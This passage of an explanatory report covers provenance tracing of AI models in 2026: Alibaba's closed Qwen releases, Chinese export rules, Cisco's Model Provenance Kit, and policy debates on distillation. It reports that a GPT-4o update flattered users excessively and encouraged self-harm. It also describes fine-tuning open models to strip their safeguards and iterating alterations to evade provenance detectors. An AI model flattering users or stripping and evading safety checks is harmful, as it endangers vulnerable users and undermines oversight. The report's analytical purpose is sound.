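| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus | Private |
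| July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba promised to publish them soon |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Private, with smaller open models to follow |

Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, says Alibaba began closing its best models with Qwen3-Max. But Компьютерное Обозрение's *Alibaba представила модель Qwen 2.5-Max AI, яка начебто перевершує DeepSeek-V3* had already described Qwen2.5-Max as closed. Jordamøn attributes the closures to Alibaba's goal of 100 billion dollars in cloud revenue within five years, since paying customers can use its best models only through its cloud. Alibaba says it will keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". Neither The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* nor TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reports a reason for withholding Qwen4-Max.

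Chinese export rules could also affect publication. On 16 October two ministries proposed banning or restricting exports of 23 AI technologies. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the draft can cover a model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train or has at least 2 trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion and Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion. Companies that license listed technology abroad, including model weights, have had to register since the day of the announcement, although Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the exact scope is unsettled.

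China's draft export controls would not ban open weights. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, says developers who publish their models would get automatic licences. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

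DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for publishing models by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with state television and quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). API access needs no export clearance, according to the same account. Selling API access would therefore be slightly simpler than publishing models, even if the automatic licences work as promised.

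### What published weights make possible

IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further with reinforcement learning and replacing some of its attention layers with a more efficient kind. This gives researchers a model and its documented derivative, each about 200 times the size of the largest model in LeaFBench. They can use the pair to check whether HuRef or AWM still detects the link when some of the attention weights have been replaced.

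Comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro could also help test the accusation of distillation. With K3 as the reference model, the test by Rawat and colleagues would show whether K3.1 Pro predicts Claude's text better than K3 does. The test could detect training on Claude's answers only if it happened after K3. Anthropic could also check K3.1 Pro for the watermark that it reportedly adds to text from its newer models.

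Few people can run a model of this size. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Loading even the smaller version takes at least 18 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. REEF requires running the model, so only people who own or rent such machines can use it on K3.1 Pro. An investigator comparing weights can instead read the files from a disk piece by piece on a much cheaper computer.

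Developers also can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Anyone who kept a copy of Pangu Pro MoE can test it today with methods that didn't exist when Huawei released it. A developer who publishes the weights of a copied model therefore has to evade future tests as well as current ones, whereas the operator of a closed service can replace the model at any time.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

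Most of the tests described so far start with a suspect model and one possible source. An investigator with no source in mind needs a library of candidates, which outsiders can build only from published models. Cisco has released such a library with its Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool that runs on an ordinary processor.

The library contains fingerprints of about 150 base models from more than 45 families and 20 publishers. The models range from 135 million to over 70 billion parameters. In scan mode, the tool compares one suspect model with the whole library and lists the closest candidates. In compare mode, it compares any two models the investigator supplies.

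The tool first reads the models' configuration files, which list settings such as the number of layers. Cisco says identical architecture specifications are enough to classify two models as related. Taken literally, that claim would contradict Cisco's warning that a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied weights. Cisco doesn't explain in its announcement how the tool tells a clear match from an ambiguous one.

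In ambiguous cases, the tool goes on to the weights and computes five signals.

| Signal | What the tool compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the vectors for different tokens relate to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | The lengths of those vectors, which partly reflect how common each word is |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The layer-normalisation weights |
| Layer energy profile | How the size of the weights changes from layer to layer |
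| Weight-value cosine | A sample of the weights, position by position |

The tool combines the signals into one score between 0 and 1, and Cisco used 0.70 as the threshold for calling two models related. Tokenizers don't count towards the score. Cisco found that independently trained models such as StableLM and Pythia share a tokenizer, so counting it would produce false matches.

If the tool can't compute a signal, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that signal out and uses the rest. This could change the verdict. Suppose all five signals counted equally and two unrelated models scored 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, with the last score coming from the direct comparison of weights. The average is 0.64, below the threshold. Without the last signal it is 0.80, and the tool would classify the models as related. Cisco calibrated the real weighting on data,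 so actual scores would differ. But the direct comparison should be near zero for independent models, so it is the worst one to lose. The Solar dispute showed how similar the normalisation weights of unrelated models can look.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and reports four errors. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers, or rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialised field. The tool identified every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised derivative and correctly classed OpenLLaMA as unrelated to Llama 2. A distilled model may have inherited no weights from the original, so missing one isn't necessarily a fault.

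The errors Cisco describes are all missed relationships, which implies no false matches among the 56 unrelated pairs. That result is compatible with an actual false positive rate of about 5 per cent. Even a much lower rate would matter in scan mode. If each of 150 independent comparisons had a 1 per cent chance of a false match, a model unrelated to everything in the library would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one false match. A match from a scan is therefore a lead to follow up with a closer comparison. Cisco's list of difficult cases doesn't include deliberately disguised copies.

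### Copies that nobody can recall

A publisher can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because removing the file from Hugging Face would not have affected the copies people already had.

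The publisher also has no account logs that would reveal misuse of copies that other people run. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Moonshot tried to deal with this before release by removing hacking data. On its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a version without the restrictions. Nobody has independently verified these figures. Someone with the weights could also train the missing skills back in.

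The number of derivatives makes tracing harder. According to Jordamøn, developers had made 113,000 variations of Qwen models by early 2026. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, by Cisco's count, and thousands more may be added each day. Checking every pair would take about 2 trillion comparisons, and Casper and colleagues consider it impractical to trace ancestry across the whole site with current methods.

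Fingerprint libraries make part of the job manageable because a computer needs to extract each model's fingerprint only once. At two minutes per model, 2 million models would take one machine about seven and a half years, or 100 machines about a month. Investigators could then use the fingerprints to sort the models into families. Finding each model's direct parent is harder, since the Qwen variations alone form more than 6 billion pairs.

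Merging complicates a model's lineage further. Suppose a base model has the weights (10, 10), and two developers fine-tune it into (11, 10) and (10, 11). Someone then merges 70 per cent of the first with 30 per cent of the second, which gives (10.7, 10.3). The merged model has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with both parents and with the base, so the score barely distinguishes them. Subtracting the base from the merged weights leaves (0.7, 0.3), which shows each parent's share.

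The subtraction works here because the investigator knows the base and both parents, and because the two developers changed different weights. If the parents are unknown and there were several rounds of merging with more fine-tuning in between, there may be no unique answer. Casper and colleagues list mixed ancestry and measuring each parent's contribution among the unsolved problems.

Public detectors also help copyists. Anyone can download Cisco's tool, alter a copied model and check whether its score has fallen below 0.70 before publishing the model. If each alteration has a 5 per cent chance of evading detection, a copyist who tries 50 independent ones has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Investigators can keep some tests private, but then the accused developer and other researchers can't repeat them. Private tests are therefore better for finding suspects than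 for proving a public accusation.

### Inspection reaches only those who publish

The Llama3-V, Pangu and Solar disputes all concerned models that anyone could download, so they are weak evidence of how often developers of closed models copy. Suppose there are 100 open and 100 closed developers, and 10 in each group have copied a model. If investigators catch 90 per cent of the open developers who copied and 30 per cent of the closed ones, they will find nine open cases and three closed ones. Open developers will seem three times as likely to copy, although the true rates are equal.

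A developer with something to hide may take these chances into account. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and no study has measured them. Let B be the benefit of publishing, L the loss if outsiders expose the copying, and p_open and p_closed the chances of exposure with and without publication. The developer expects B − p_open · L from publishing and −p_closed · L from keeping the model closed. Publishing is therefore better only if

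B > (p_open − p_closed) · L

If the chances are 0.9 and 0.3 and the loss is 100, a developer publishes only if the gain is more than 60. A developer who would gain 50 keeps the model closed. The table shows how the choice changes as tests improve, with B = 50 and L = 100 throughout.

| p_open | p_closed | Copyist's choice | Resulting chance of exposure | Copying pays if its gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
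| 0.6 | 0.3 | Publish | 0.6 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Keep closed | 0.3 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Publish | 0.9 | 90 |

Tests on published weights improve from the first row to the second, but the copyist's chance of exposure falls by half because the copyist stops publishing weights. In the third row, tests on closed models have improved too. Keeping the model closed now protects the copyist less, so the copyist publishes the weights and will probably be caught.

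The last column covers the earlier decision whether to copy. An honest developer who publishes gains 50. In the second row, a copyist who keeps the model closed gets the gain from copying minus an expected loss of 30, so copying is worthwhile only if that gain is above 80. Better tests on published weights therefore deter some developers from copying and lead the remaining copyists to keep their models closed. Better text-only tests, or a court's power to order access to the weights, would deter copying without giving developers a reason to keep their models closed.

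Real developers differ from this one in at least two ways. Evidence can come from sources that publishing the weights doesn't affect, such as the account logs behind the accusations against Moonshot, which narrows the gap between p_open and p_closed. The loss may also be small; for example, Moonshot congratulated Cursor when Composer 2's origin came out.

### Whether anyone has closed for this reason

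The Straits Times, TecAdmin and Jordamøn don't mention a fear of inspection in their reports on Alibaba's closed models. A company with that fear would be unlikely to announce it, so the timing of Alibaba's decisions is more informative. Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max private in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic accused it of anything. In July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic's letter to the senators, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). A company trying to avoid inspection would have had little reason to make that promise.

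Qwen4-Max fits the theory somewhat better, because Alibaba withheld it two months after Anthropic published much larger figures for Alibaba's use of Claude, but it fits the commercial explanation equally well. The Straits Times also links new security measures in Qwen4-Max to worries about hacking by open-weight models, which could be a third reason for caution.

Moonshot is the clearest counterexample. It released the weights of K3.1 Pro despite accusations from Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. It could have nothing to hide, expect no serious penalty, or believe that keeping the weights private would offer little protection when the evidence against it comes from logs.

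Keeping a model closed is, on its own, weak evidence of copying. Suppose 10 per cent of developers have copied a model. Of those, 80 per cent keep their models closed, but so do 40 per cent of the others, for commercial reasons. A developer with a closed model then has an 18 per cent chance of having copied, which is higher than 10 per cent but far too low to justify an accusation.

### Three positions on open releases

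Casper and colleagues see provenance tools as a safeguard that could help developers keep releasing open-weight models. If investigators find a model trained for crime, they can use such a tool to identify its parent and learn which original safeguards failed and which related models may have the same weakness. The researchers also argue that controlling the risks would protect open models from a political backlash.

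Developers have so far shown little public interest in using provenance methods for safety. Casper and colleagues found no mention of this use in the technical reports of the ten most downloaded language-model families released in 2025, though the developers may use such methods without writing about them. Investigators can also use these methods only to find a dangerous copy, not to remove it.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, says that once one Chinese developer has trained its model on an American model's answers, other Chinese developers can freely distil from that model. Open weights make this even easier, because no provider can close an account or limit the number of requests. According to CNAS, distillation saves Chinese companies some of their scarce computing power. CNAS also reports that a Chinese military unit responsible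 for psychological warfare has worked on a system that uses DeepSeek's technology.

CNAS concedes that nobody can measure how much Chinese models gain from distillation. A direct test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a focus by their developers on commercially useful skills.

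Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, fears that the response will do more harm to American research than to Chinese companies. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he agrees that providers should block jailbreaking and the use of false identities, but wants to call this abuse rather than "distillation attacks". Distillation itself is an ordinary technique. Ai2 used outputs from both open and closed models to train Olmo, and Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

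Lambert worries about vague rules that would make Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use, though he doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright. Academics and small companies depend on these Chinese models, and he estimates that replacements would take at least six months to build and establish.

Lambert and CNAS both want to stop unauthorised access but differ mainly over how far penalties should reach. CNAS proposes sanctioning the resellers first and, if distillation continues, imposing full sanctions on the developers. Full sanctions could also make American companies wary of a developer's published models, which is close to what Lambert fears.

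Provenance tests would be a poor basis for rules that penalise the models themselves. A model's traces of Claude may have come through another developer's model, as may be the case with Kimi K3. Lambert says Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. If some of those Chinese models had learned from Claude, a rule against models with traces of Claude might also apply to Nvidia's. Rules against fraudulent accounts would avoid this problem, but enforcing them depends on the providers' logs.

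### If releases continue, shrink or stop

If Moonshot, Mistral and DeepSeek keep publishing their best models, outsiders can keep testing them and adding them to reference libraries. This work will grow with the number of derivatives, and testing the largest models will require expensive machines. Copyists will also have better models to start from. Investigators will then benefit most from methods that stay accurate after a model is merged or disguised, and from tests that include enough unrelated models to measure rare false matches.

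Most developers may also do what Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, keeping the flagship closed and publishing smaller models. People can run and fine-tune small models on ordinary hardware, so investigators could still trace many derivatives. For the flagship, they would have only its text and whatever else the service returns.

A small open-weight model might reveal something about its developer's flagship, depending on how it was made. A model pruned from the flagship would inherit some of its weights, and AWM linked a one-billion-parameter Llama model to the larger one it came from. A model distilled from the flagship might carry weak traces of the flagship's own teachers, while a model trained separately might reveal nothing. The developer also chooses which models to publish, so a developer with something to hide could release a model with a clean history.

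If nearly all developers stopped releasing weights, existing open models would remain available, but investigators would have no new generations to add to their reference libraries. A company could obtain another's new weights only by theft or private agreement, so more disputes would concern distillation. Anthropic or OpenAI could still search its own logs and look for its watermarks in a rival's text, but nobody else could check the results unless a court or regulator obtained access.

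Developers could also publish only part of a model. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which users run most of the layers themselves and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers. They see it as a trial stage before full release. Outsiders could still inspect some of the model, because AWM compares models layer by layer and should work on the public layers alone. But the user's computer and the developer's server must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.
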